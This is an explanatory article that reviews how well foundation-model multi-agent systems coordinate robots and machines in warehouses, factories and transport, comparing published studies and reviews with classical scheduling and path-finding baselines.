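# Foundation-model multi-agent systems in logistics, manufacturing and transport: what has been demonstrated

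## What these systems are and how their reliability and benefit are measured

A foundation-model multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or machines in which a large pretrained model makes some of the decisions. The model may be a language model like those behind chatbots, or a related model trained on camera images and robot movements. Researchers and companies have proposed such systems for warehouses, factories and roads, and *Generative Multi-Agent Collaboration in Embodied AI* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) already describes "transformative effects". All three settings had working coordination software long before foundation models existed, and that software is the baseline for the new systems to beat.

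Warehouse robots are one example of machines that must be coordinated. In the warehouse system built by Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012, goods sit on square shelving units about a metre wide, called pods. Low robots drive under the pods, lift them and carry them to stations at the edge of the floor, where a worker takes out the item for an order. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, estimated that a hypothetical bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day would need 25 picking stations and about 200 robots.

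The system has to determine which of the 200 robots fetches which pod, then plan each robot's route through aisles too narrow for two loaded robots to pass each other. It also has to choose which station goes first when several need the same pod. These decisions affect one another. For example, the nearest robot is a poor choice if its route leads into a jam.

In Kiva's warehouse system, a central program called the Job Manager assigned work by rules of thumb, such as weighing a pod's distance against the number of needed items on it. Each robot's own software then planned its route. Kiva's engineers did not look for the best overall plan because orders arrived all day, there were tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of storage bins to choose from, and nobody could predict how fast a human picker would work. By 2008, one Staples warehouse in Pennsylvania was running well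 over 150 robots around the clock with this system, which used no foundation model.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, such as text, images or robot movements, and then adapt to many tasks. A language model is a foundation model that reads and writes text, and some also accept images as input. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

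An embodied agent is a robot, vehicle or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that need coordination because their actions affect one another. Software developers also use "agent" to mean a program built around a language model, which can cause confusion. Wu and colleagues distinguish collaboration among several robots from collaboration among several models inside one robot, where one model might plan and another check the plan. A robot that runs several cooperating models is still one embodied agent.

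Coordination can be centralised, with one planner that receives all the information and assigns work to every agent, or decentralised, with each agent deciding for itself and exchanging messages with the others. Li, An and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* that a central planner can aim for the best overall result, but it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and the whole group depends on it. Decentralised groups survive the loss of a member more easily but need more communication. Real systems often mix the two, as Kiva's did by assigning jobs centrally and planning routes separately.

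### The older methods

Assigning tasks to robots well is harder than finding a tolerable assignment. Suppose robot A is 1 metre from task 1 and 2 metres from task 2, while robot B is 2 metres from task 1 and 10 metres from task 2. A greedy rule assigns the closest pair first, so A takes task 1 and B drives 10 metres to task 2, for a total of 11 metres. An algorithm that considers all pairs together sends A to task 2 and B to task 1, for a total of 4 metres. *GRAND* (Gaber, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) used both methods as baselines, which are existing methods that a new one is compared against. It also used the winning entry from the scheduling track of the 2024 League of Robot Runners, a fleet-software competition with 22 teams. That entry is also a heuristic, which ranks pairs of robots and tasks by a specially designed score.

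The routing problem is called multi-agent path finding. Ma and Koenig (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Buzzword Explained*, define it on a grid of square cells. Obstacles fill some cells, every robot has a starting cell and a goal cell, and in each time step a robot either waits or moves to a free neighbouring cell. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell in the same step or swap cells.

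Search algorithms solve this problem. Suppose the shortest paths of robots A and B both lead through the same crossing at step 3. Conflict-based search, one of the best-known methods, first plans each robot's path while ignoring the other robots. It then finds the collision and splits the problem into two cases, one where A may not be on the crossing at step 3 and one where B may not. It replans the restricted robot's path in each case, continues from the case with the shorter total path length, and repeats this until no collision remains. The final set of paths is provably the best one. But each collision can double the number of cases, so twenty collisions can produce about a million cases in the worst case.

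Prioritised planning avoids this growth. The robots are ranked and plan in that order, each avoiding the paths already planned. The method is fast, but with an unlucky ranking it can produce long detours or fail to find a solution when one exists.

In a working warehouse, a robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) handles this with a planner that resolves only the collisions in the next few steps, lets the robots move, and then plans again. It ignores later collisions because new goals would change that part of the plan anyway. The planner handled up to 1,000 simulated robots, which filled 38.9% of the free cells, assuming that every robot carries out its plan perfectly.

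*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a decentralised way for networked computers to share out work, using a group of sensors that map vehicle traffic as its example. A machine with a task announces it to the others, along with the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Eligible machines compare announcements and bid on one that suits them, and the announcing machine awards the task to the best bidder. In a factory, a cart carrying a steel plate might announce a drilling job. A drill without the right bit would not bid. If one of the other drills could start in four minutes and another in nine, the cart would go to the first. A winner can also split its task and announce the parts itself. Programs can process such fixed messages quickly, but an engineer has to define every type of task and the contents of its bids beforehand.

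Many factories use an even simpler method, a dispatching rule that picks the next job whenever a machine becomes free. One such rule is *shortest job first*. If jobs of 2, 5 and 10 minutes are waiting at one machine, this rule finishes them after 2, 7 and 17 minutes, an average of 8.7 minutes. In the reverse order, they finish after 10, 15 and 17 minutes, an average of 14. *The robust single machine scheduling problem with uncertain release and processing times* (2014) gives the general result that shortest job first minimizes the sum of finishing times on a single machine if all jobs are there at the start.

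If the 10-minute job is due at minute 10 and the others at minute 20, shortest job first delivers the long job 7 minutes late, while earliest due date first delivers everything on time. The second rule minimises the worst lateness on one machine, according to *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), and does not depend on how long the jobs take. *Multi-criteria scheduling of realistic flexible job shop* (2023) notes that no rule does well on every measure in real workshops with many machines. Beating one rule on one measure is therefore little evidence that a new scheduler is better overall.

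### Where a foundation model can enter

The most obvious place for a language model is at the top of the system, as a task planner that reads an instruction or a breakdown report, divides the work into tasks and assigns them to machines. Li, An and colleagues found that in many designs the model works out the tasks and their dependencies, and a conventional solver then computes the schedule. This uses the strengths of both, but if the model misreads the instruction, the solver will optimize the schedule for the wrong problem.

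Language models can also negotiate between machines. Each machine has its own model, and the models exchange messages in ordinary language until they have a joint plan. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, contrast this kind of structured conversation with explicit protocols such as the contract net. Conversation can handle situations for which no engineer wrote a message type, but it takes more text. In one experiment that Li, An and colleagues review, fully decentralised dialogue did badly as the team grew, because the accumulated messages reached the limit on how much text the model could take in.

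A foundation model can make forecasts for other software to use, without making decisions itself. DeepFleet, trained on warehouse records, predicts how a fleet will move and where jams will form (Amazon Robotics, *DeepFleet*, 2025). A foundation model can also control a single robot. For example, a vision-language-action model uses images of a bin of parts to move the arm that picks one out. This skill is valuable, but it is different from coordination, and robots that have it may still be scheduled by very old software.

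A foundation model can also write the coordination software beforehand. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents develop a route planner and dispatcher for simulated warehouses of KNAPP, a maker of warehouse automation. The agents proposed changes, wrote the code, ran it in simulation and looked for the cause of delays, while people directed the search. This took about 178 hours and $4,800 of model use. The finished program is ordinary code, and no foundation model runs while the robots work.

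### Three questions for every case

All of these can be called "AI-coordinated robots", but they differ in whether a foundation model is in the decision loop, so that its output changes what the machines do as they work, whether there is more than one embodied agent, and whether the model coordinates the agents.

In a hypothetical warehouse with forty carts, a language model receives the open orders and the position of each cart every minute, and decides which cart takes which order. The answer to all three questions is yes, although the model coordinates only the tasks and a conventional planner finds the routes.

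A hypothetical factory, by contrast, has twelve robot arms, each with a vision-language-action model that moves parts from a bin to a tray. Production software that predates foundation models decides which tray goes to which arm. The factory has a foundation model in the loop and twelve embodied agents, but the answer to the last question is no. If eleven arms were removed, the model in the remaining arm would have exactly the same task as before, whereas the warehouse model would have almost nothing left to do if there were only one cart.

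Only the warehouse would be evidence that foundation models can coordinate machines, although a press release could describe both sites as a fleet of AI-powered robots. The KNAPP program is a borderline case. Foundation models designed the coordination of up to 65 simulated robots, but none is used during operation, so the answer to the first question is no.

### Measuring benefit

Cycle time is the time one repetition of a task takes, and throughput is the amount of work finished per hour. For one worker at one station, throughput is the inverse of cycle time. Wurman and colleagues report that Kiva robots presented a new pod face every six seconds, or 600 order lines an hour, where an order line is one product on an order. That figure was for picks of single items, and the company reproduced it for extended periods in its test facility. For the bookseller, they used a more cautious figure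 of 500 in their calculations.

In a fleet, the two measures can diverge because robots get in each other's way. Eder and colleagues reran one of the best entries from the League of Robot Runners on a grid with 819 free cells. It completed about 1,957 tasks in 800 time steps with 400 robots, but only about 1,280 tasks in 1,000 steps with 700 robots. Faster individual robots would not have solved this. Units also differ between studies. Li, Tinka and colleagues count goals reached per time step, while Eder and colleagues count finished orders per hour in their warehouse tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

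Benefit is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the result more than the new method does. On one simulated floor, the program that the coding agents wrote for KNAPP completed 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own planner, which engineers had calibrated for that floor. On another floor, the gain was 575%, but Eder and colleagues note that nobody had calibrated the planner for that floor. The 59% figure is therefore the better measure of the program's benefit.

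### Measuring reliability

The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. Comparing two success rates requires knowing what counted as an attempt, and whether a robot that dropped a part and picked it up again was counted as a success or a failure. An intervention occurs when a person has to correct, restart or take over from a machine. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of activity, such as an hour, a task or a kilometre driven.

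A success rate that sounds excellent can be poor in daily use. A robot that does one task a minute for ten hours does 600 tasks in a shift. At 99% success it fails about 6 times per shift, and at 99.9% about 0.6 times, or three times in five shifts. For a fleet of 200 such robots, 99% means 1,200 failures a shift, or two a minute. Assuming each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, ten people would spend the whole shift fixing failures. At 99.9%, one person would be enough. A failure that the robot corrects by itself may take only seconds, so the intervention rate is often a better guide to cost than the success rate.

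Tasks with several steps are harder still. If every step has to work and the steps fail independently, the probability that the whole sequence works is the product of the individual probabilities, or pⁿ for n steps with success rate p each. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) and twenty steps about 82%. For all ten steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to reach about 99.9%. A system in which one language model plans a job, a second receives the plan and a third moves a robot arm is such a chain, unless something in the system detects and corrects errors.

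Establishing high reliability also takes many trials. A robot that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure, so a perfect score in 20 trials does not rule out a true success rate of 90%. A team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in a thousand fails. Our invented robot would make that many attempts in five shifts, but a laboratory that has to reset the scene by hand after each attempt will rarely complete so many.

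Technology readiness levels describe how close a technology is to practical use. The scale runs from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in operation. Henkel and colleagues group levels 1 to 3 as research, 4 to 6 as development (from laboratory validation to demonstration), and 7 to 9 as deployment. A high level does not imply a low failure rate, and a machine can be in daily operation and still need a person beside it.

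### Kinds of test and kinds of evidence

An open-loop test compares a system's predictions with a recording. For example, a model might predict that robot 17 will turn left at the next crossing, and the recording shows whether it did. The prediction has no effect on how the robots move. In a closed-loop test, which can run in a simulator or on real machines, the system's decisions change what happens next. If it sends robot 17 to the right, the robots behind it face different conditions, and a small mistake can grow into a jam. Good open-loop results are a reason to try a closed-loop test, but they cannot replace one.

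The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" describe planners as well as tests. An open-loop planner writes its whole plan once, while a closed-loop planner checks the result of each step and corrects the rest of the plan. Li, An and colleagues found that open-loop planning with language models consistently does worse than closed-loop planning.

It also matters who produced the evidence, and where. A simulation is easy to repeat, so researchers can compare methods under identical conditions, but it contains only the difficulties programmed into it, and the people who publish the comparison have usually built the winning method. A laboratory trial adds physical problems such as slipping grippers and bad camera images, but often covers only a few dozen attempts at a task the researchers chose. Operating records capture real work at full scale, but the company that owns them decides what outsiders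 see. Company reports can describe months of real service and omit the number of failures, because their purpose is to win over customers and investors. The Kiva article partly shares this weakness. All three authors worked for the firm, one had founded it, and they published only the results their customers permitted. Literature reviews can correct for one enthusiastic team, but not for a whole field that tests in simulators. Public records, such as the incident reports that regulators require from operators of driverless vehicles, give companies the least choice over what to disclose. However, they cover only the events named in the rules, and the companies still write most of the entries.

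## What reviews of the published research find

In the abstract of their February 2025 review, Wu and colleagues write that they demonstrate the "transformative effects" of foundation models in embodied multi-agent systems. In the introduction, they name transport, logistics and manufacturing as promising fields but say only that the new agents "could transform" how machines work together. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because almost none of the examples come from those three fields.

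The review's main table lists 24 representative systems. Only three ran on physical robots as well as in a simulator, and all three did household tasks. Most of the others ran in simulated homes or in games such as Minecraft and Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Two ran in grid worlds, which reduce a floor to square cells and leave out the physics. No entry is set in a warehouse or factory or on a road. The closest is a task called grid transportation. Another table lists 11 simulators, none of which models a warehouse, a factory or traffic.

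Wu and colleagues class six of the 24 as cooperation between several models inside a single system, so those six are not groups of machines either. One entry, from 2020, uses a purpose-built neural network to answer questions about its surroundings and contains no foundation model.

Transport and delivery get one short paragraph, based on two studies, and manufacturing has no section of its own in the chapter on applications. In their discussion of open problems, Wu and colleagues concede that most research takes place in simulation, only a few studies use real-world data, and the number of cooperating agents is still small. They also found no agreed standard for measuring how well a group of embodied agents cooperates.

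### The two transport studies

Neither study involves moving goods or passengers. *REBEL* (Gupte, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a search for pollution leaking from a warehouse. A satellite has marked 30 suspicious places in an area of 2 by 2 kilometres, and a team of five people and seven robots has to photograph each place and decide whether it is a real hazard. The robots differ in speed and camera quality, and the simulated people differ in skill and get tired. A language model decides who takes which place before the mission starts.

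The model first writes general rules, such as sending faster robots to more distant places. It then applies them in simulated practice missions, and the program stores the assignments and results. For a new mission, the program finds the most relevant rules and the most similar past missions and adds them to the model's instructions. Ten stored missions per objective were enough. The strongest baseline, a neural network that learned by trial and error, took about 24 hours to train on a data-centre chip.

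Over 100 trials, the language model scored 125.1 points for task performance, compared with 137.9 for the trained network and 101.6 for a conventional optimiser. Without the rules and stored missions, it scored 102.8. It finished missions about 2% faster than the trained network when the objective was speed, but gave people 3.5% more work than the network did when the objective was to reduce their workload. The language model came close to the trained network, the best older method, with far less preparation, but did not clearly beat it.

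Gupte and colleagues also changed the team at the last minute. The language model's score dropped to 106.0 with fewer members and, oddly, to 107.9 with more. When the trained network proposed the assignments and the language model adapted them to the new team, the scores were much higher, at 129.7 with fewer members and 158.9 with more. The researchers ran neither older method on its own in this test, because both are designed for a fixed team. But an operator can usually rerun an optimiser with a new list of members, so the test does not show that a language model was necessary.

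The other study, *Hierarchical LLMs In-the-loop Optimization* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024), has a different Wu as its first author. Its robots follow moving targets through zones where their sensors or radio links could fail. One language model decides which robot follows which target. Another sets the four weights that a conventional optimiser gives to tracking accuracy, energy use and the two kinds of danger zone when it calculates the robots' movements. A checking program discards any assignment that gives a robot too many targets or leaves a target without a robot.

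In simulations with two to eight robots, OpenAI's GPT-4o model always produced a valid assignment, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when a few robots had to follow many targets. A valid assignment has the right format and breaks no limits, but it can still be a poor one. The researchers compared tracking quality across three set-ups in one scenario with two drones and four targets. Adding the language models lowered the accumulated tracking error by 2.7% and cut sensor failures from 31 to 23. When a person also typed in that the tracking was poor, the error fell by 15.9% and sensor failures fell to 19. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the human comment, but the study did not test a person adjusting the weights without a language model.

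The team also flew two real drones that followed two ground robots, indoors and outdoors, so language models did coordinate several physical machines. At first the model assigned both drones to follow both robots, which left it unclear whether they were following either. After a supervisor remarked that the drones did not seem to be tracking, the model assigned each drone one robot. The team reports no success rate or baseline comparison for the flights. The table of 24 systems lists this study as "Minecraft navigation", apparently because of a mix-up in the references.

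### A count of industrial systems

Henkel and colleagues searched specifically for industrial systems. On 8 September 2025 they queried four databases for work published since 2020, found 2,341 different records and kept 88. Each had to describe an implementation or case study in which a foundation model took part in control or decision-making. Eighty of the 88 date from 2024 or 2025.

The review places 66 papers (75.0%) at the development stage, technology readiness levels 4 to 6. Fourteen (15.9%) are at lower levels, and eight (9.1%) are at levels 7 to 9. Henkel and colleagues conclude that teams build laboratory demonstrators quickly but rarely get them into operation. The top group can include prototypes, since level 7 does not require regular operation. The reviewers often had to infer a paper's level from its description of the tests.

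Henkel and colleagues do not name the eight papers in the top group or publish grades for individual papers, so readers cannot check which deployed systems the eight describe, or whether any of those systems directed a group of machines. If the eight papers were spread evenly across the fields, about two would concern production or logistics.

Nineteen of the 88 papers deal with production and seven with logistics. The largest groups are industrial operations and networks, such as power grids and cloud computing (34 papers), and engineering design (28). The operations group includes three transport papers, one each on drone missions, how long buses should wait at stops, and a driving assistant.

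Many of the 26 production and logistics papers describe systems that do not coordinate machines. The production systems include a troubleshooting chatbot, a tool that generates control code and a system for managing farm data. One logistics system automates bidding for purchasing contracts. Others come closer to coordinating machines, including a truck-dispatching platform, a proof of concept for warehouse management and a delivery system that combines drones, ground vehicles and boats.

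### The move away from planning and negotiation

Henkel and colleagues compared the papers they reviewed with 59 reports on older industrial agent systems, which Reinpold, Wagner and colleagues (2023) had collected in *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins*. The two teams share members and use the same categories. Henkel and colleagues report that planning made up 35.6% of stated purposes in the older reports and 6.5% in the papers they reviewed. Planning determines what a factory makes, when, and with which machines. Scheduling fixes what each machine does at what time, days or weeks ahead. Much of the coordination between machines in a factory consists of planning, scheduling and dispatching.

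These two percentages measure different things. The 35.6% from Reinpold and colleagues is a share of reports, nearly all of which they gave a single purpose. (Their percentages add up to 105%, so they cannot be shares of all purposes.) The 6.5% from Henkel and colleagues is a share of the 230 purposes they gave to 88 papers, an average of 2.6 per paper. Planning is a purpose of 15 of those papers, or 17.0%. The last column of the table gives the other purposes as shares of papers too.

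| Purpose | Older systems, share of 59 reports | Foundation-model systems, share of 230 purposes | Foundation-model systems, share of 88 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% | 17.0% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Dispatching | 13.6% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% | 26.1% |
| Diagnosis and fault management | 13.6% | 10.4% | 27.3% |
| User assistance | 0% | 30.9% | 80.7% |

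As a share of papers, planning still falls by half, but scheduling and dispatching fall only slightly, and control becomes more common. This count makes each purpose look too common in the new systems compared with the older review, because it includes every purpose of a paper, while the older review mostly recorded one. The real change probably lies between the two counts. By either count, the most common purpose of the new systems is to assist people, which is a goal in four out of five papers.

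The figures for negotiation are easier to compare because both are shares of papers. Negotiation between agents, as in the contract net protocol, appeared in about 42% of the older reports but in three of the 88 newer papers (3.4%). Henkel and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the shift towards assisting people. They add that the new systems typically contain few agents, which leaves little to negotiate. They suspect that planning declined because foundation models are not reliable enough, and they judge that conventional algorithms are still better at well-defined calculations such as scheduling and route planning.

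Coordination in a broader sense appears in 60 of the 88 papers, about as often as in the older reports. But the coordinated agents can be programs, so this is not a count of papers that involve several machines. Thirty papers show some robustness to disturbances, also close to the older share. Most systems in both groups have not been shown to keep working when a part fails.

### What the papers say goes wrong

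Henkel and colleagues counted 308 mentions of limitations. The most common, with 44 mentions, is that results may not carry over to real conditions, for example because a team tested only in simulation or at a single site. Hallucination and unstable output, with 33 mentions, include answers that change from one run to the next, arithmetic errors and plans that no machine can execute. Scarce or poor data also have 33 mentions, and computing costs and delays have 29. Another 22 concern sensitivity to the wording of instructions.

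These numbers are a poor guide to how severe each weakness is. A thorough paper may list six weaknesses while a short paper on a worse system lists none. A rarely mentioned weakness can also rule a model out. For example, a model that takes twenty seconds to decide cannot control a conveyor that needs a decision within two. Teams can also report only the problems that their tests could reveal.

### How far robots have got in each sector

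*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, November 2026) grades robots on four levels by how much work people can hand over to them. At the first level, a robot performs a single action, such as grasping a cup. At the second, it completes a whole task, and at the third, a workflow of connected tasks. At the fourth, it fills a role over a long period.

| Sector | Reported reach | Evidence | Level needed |
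|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Single actions to complete tasks, in shifts of up to ten hours | Company reports without intervention counts | Workflow to role |
| Logistics | Single actions per robot; fleets in structured warehouses | Company reports; people take over difficult items in picking | Workflow to role |
| Mobility | Complete tasks to workflows on each trip, in restricted areas | Company reports | Workflow to role, in wider areas |

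The levels measure responsibility rather than coordination, so a warehouse with thousands of robots can still be at the lowest level. For logistics, the table lists fleet orchestration as something foundation models "could add". In every case where a company discloses who steps in when a robot cannot cope, a person does. The paper recommends that companies publish the number of interventions per task or per shift. It also notes that no company report sets in advance all the conditions for claiming a level.

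Grid Robotics gives low grades even though it argues in favour of foundation models in robotics. It also reports rapid progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models matched or beat specially trained robot software on many benchmarks within weeks of Astra's release. But when such a model directs a robot, its decisions come several to forty seconds apart, and nearly all the tests cover single tasks in one work area or room.

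Other reviews define levels differently. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks industry agents on a five-level scale, from "process execution systems" to "adaptive social systems", with collaboration between several agents starting at level 4. The scale measures how sophisticated an agent is, so a system could reach level 4 in a simulator without ever having run in a factory. Tang and colleagues describe turning research on general agents into industrial productivity as a significant challenge.

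### Publication lag, secrecy and screening

By December 2026, the search by Henkel and colleagues was fifteen months old, and many of the papers it found had used even older models. Findings about hallucination and delays may therefore be out of date. Better models do not change the finding that few of these earlier systems were tested in the field.

Companies also leave much of their work unpublished. Henkel and colleagues point out that firms may keep mature systems confidential, or have little reason to write a paper once a system is past the prototype stage. The 9.1% therefore covers only published systems, and the share among all existing systems may be higher. The review also excluded purely conceptual work, which lowers the share of early-stage research in its results.

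A language model scored every title and abstract for relevance, and the team set the cut-off using samples that people had labelled. The team also checked some of the rejected records by hand and decided on the remaining papers after reading the full texts. The team does not report how many relevant papers the model missed. If only 1% of the 2,253 excluded records belonged in the review, about 23 papers would be missing, equal to about a quarter of the 88 included. The reference list also has some entries that should have been excluded. One is a paper on detecting fake news, and another is a duplicate, because one study of simulation models is counted both as a preprint under engineering design and as a conference paper under production.

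The search terms also matter, because they include "factory" and "logistic" but not "robot", "vehicle" or "warehouse". The 88 papers include none of the 24 systems in the table by Wu and colleagues, nor the pollution study. One review mostly covers robots outside industry, and the other mostly covers industrial software that directs no robots. Neither review averages the success rates or throughput gains across its studies, and the tasks and baselines differ so much that such an average would mean little.

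## Simulation studies of robot fleets and production scheduling

Most simulations in which a language model directs several machines use the same loop. A program describes the state of the floor in text, and the model plans what each machine should do. A checker rejects invalid plans and gives the reason, and the model revises them. Once a plan passes, the machines carry out all or part of it, and the loop starts again from the new state.

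### The prompt-check-revise loop

The prompt has to contain everything the model needs to make a decision. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, gave the model the task, the previous moves, the position of every box and the moves available to each robot. Li, An and colleagues note that without a description of each robot's abilities, models may assign a robot tasks it physically cannot do.

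Suppose a warehouse has three parallel aisles, each wide enough for one robot. The aisles are six steps long and two steps apart, and a cross-aisle joins them at each end. Robots A and B stand at the lower ends of aisles 1 and 2, and robot C stands at the upper end of aisle 3. Each aisle holds one box to collect, four steps from the robot in that aisle. Then a carton falls in aisle 2, between robot B and its box.

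The program adds the carton to the description. The model still sends each robot up or down its own aisle, and the checker reports that B's route runs into an obstacle. The model then sends B through aisle 1, but the checker reports that B would hit A, which is still picking up its box there. A detour through aisle 3 also fails, because B and C would enter the same square at step 4. Next, the model swaps B's and C's jobs, so that C takes the box in aisle 2, which it can reach from above, and B takes the one in aisle 3. This plan passes, and all three robots arrive after four steps.

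The checker would also have accepted a much worse plan, in which B waits for A to leave aisle 1 and then makes the 12-step detour, because it finds only the errors it was programmed to look for. Chen, Arkin and colleagues checked the format of the answer and whether each move was on the list, but not whether two robots would collide. A collision ended the trial as a failure.

Some teams use another language model as the checker. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026), GPT-4 writes the plan and a different model, such as Mistral 7B, reviews it. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024) decided against using a language model as the checker in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* because their model did not reliably detect collisions, which a simple program finds almost instantly.

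### One planner or many

Chen, Arkin and colleagues used the loop to compare four ways of dividing the planning among models. In the decentralised version, each robot had its own model, and the models exchanged messages in turn until one produced a joint plan. In the centralised version, one model planned for all the robots. The other two versions combined these approaches. In one, a central model proposed an initial plan and the robots' models then discussed it. In the other, a central model made the plan, each robot's model checked its own part, and objections went back to the central model.

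The tasks were simplified warehouse jobs on a flat grid. Robot arms passed boxes from square to square, in versions with and without the risk of two boxes landing on the same spot. Mobile robots carried boxes to a target area, and groups of robots lifted boxes of unknown weight. Teams had 4 to 32 robots in the box-passing tasks and 4 to 10 in the other two. Each figure in the table covers 40 trials with GPT-4, ten for each of four team sizes.

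| Task | Decentralised | Discussion of a central opening plan | Centralised | Central plan with robots' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing boxes | 25.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing boxes, collisions possible | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Carrying boxes in a warehouse | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 100% |

The decentralised models often repeated each other or kept proposing the same move, and useful information got lost in the growing text. The single central planner performed about as well as the feedback version with small teams on the easier tasks, but did worse than it as teams grew. However, in successful warehouse runs the feedback version made about 5.5 times as many model calls as the central planner and used 9.2 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for.

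The feedback version's lead was largest in the two tasks where collisions were possible. Chen, Arkin and colleagues give an example where the robots' models detected a coming collision and the central model corrected the plan. A conventional collision checker could have detected it with very little computation, so part of the advantage may come from a gap in the checker they used. They did not test a central planner with a better checker.

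Chen, Arkin and colleagues also limited each prompt to 3,500 tokens, because their version of GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens, prompt and answer combined, and GPT-3.5 only 4,097. By early 2024 some models accepted 200,000, so the exact percentages are out of date. Newer studies disagree about whether central or decentralised planning is better. *COHERENT* (2024) cites the comparison by Chen, Arkin and colleagues as a reason to use one central model, and *IMR-LLM* (2026), on industrial robots, also favours central planning because dialogue becomes unstable as the number of robots and rounds increases. But *DynaHMRC* (2026), in which each robot plans for itself, performed more consistently than COHERENT, whose results got worse as the team and the text grew. With a small model, DynaHMRC needed about 1,099 tokens per call, compared with 2,227 for COHERENT. These figures don't measure total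 token use, since every robot in a decentralised team makes its own calls.

*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) reports that a central planner was cheaper for two agents in a driving simulator, though the difference shrank as the tasks became harder. In the same simulator, the model's routes were consistently valid when the map listed which points were connected. When the map gave only coordinates, the model sometimes found shorter routes but also sent vehicles to points off the map.

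Newer models can assign goals well without a central planner. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 chose goals on a grid. Their makespan, the time until the last agent finishes, was close to an optimal solver's and consistently better than a greedy rule's. Including an optimal solver makes this a fairer test than most. But the solver still did better, and the optimal assignment is easy to compute for a small team.

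### Planning paths

Path finding is harder for a language model than assignment, because the right move for one robot depends on where all the others will be. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina had GPT-4 Turbo choose a move for every robot at each step, while a program checked for collisions with robots and walls. They tested five combinations of start and goal positions per setting. A run failed if it took more than three times as many steps as the best plan, or if the model got the same step wrong five times in a row.

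On an empty 8-by-8 grid, the model succeeded every time with up to eight robots and 60% of the time with 16. On a larger grid divided into rooms, it succeeded 100% of the time with two robots, 80% with four and 20% with eight. In a maze, it failed every time, even with two robots. When it had to write the whole plan at once, it almost never succeeded on any map.

Collisions caused few of these failures. Only one step-by-step run failed because the model could not produce a valid step. In the other failed runs, the robots took far too many steps, and in 77% of failures they were moving back and forth in one area, which a checker that looks at one step at a time cannot detect. In large or complex scenarios, the limit on text length forced the researchers to restart the conversation every seven to ten steps, which erased the record of where the robots had already been.

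Chen, Koenig and Dilkina waited 15 to 30 seconds for each step, so a plan of 50 steps would take 12 to 25 minutes. They also estimated that 1,000 robots would require 5 million tokens, but their own figures (250 tokens per robot per step, for 50 steps) give 12.5 million. By comparison, the conventional planner used as a baseline in *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 4.8 milliseconds per call for 100 robots.

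A later study, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), combined a language model with a neural network trained for path finding. On an empty grid with ten robots, this raised the success rate from 62.5% for GPT alone to 80%. With 16 robots, the combination's success rate fell to 65.6%, while the models without the network stayed below 60%.

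In two papers from autumn 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues still write that language models fail at direct path planning, and Eder and colleagues write that the approach struggles beyond small examples. Both papers cite versions of the work by Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, but neither group repeated the test with a current model. Today's models may well find paths through the rooms and perhaps the maze, but they would also have to be more than a thousand times faster to be useful in a warehouse.

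### Calling the model only when robots are stuck

A slow model can still be useful if it is rarely needed. *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) left ordinary movement to a small neural network on each robot, designed to avoid collisions and keep the robots within radio range of one another. Because the robots have to stay in range, one stuck behind a wall can hold up the whole team.

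A program watches for two signs of such a deadlock, a low average speed and a large average distance from the goals. It then sends a foundation model a description or picture of the obstacles seen so far. The model picks one robot as leader and gives it a few points to drive to, and the others line up behind it. After 100 time steps, about 30 seconds of simulated time, the robots return to normal. The model therefore never controls collision avoidance, and a bad answer delays the robots but should not cause a crash.

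The team tested this in 20 simulated rooms with 5 robots each, 20 mazes with 25 and 11 mazes with 50. Without help, no robot reached its goal, because the researchers had chosen environments where the robots always get stuck. With a randomly chosen leader and route, fewer than half arrived. In the large mazes, most of the foundation models brought a larger share of robots to their goals than A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. Models that received text did better than models that received a picture. A picture always took about 1,000 tokens, but the text grew with every obstacle the robots discovered, and for 50 robots it was too long for two of the older models.

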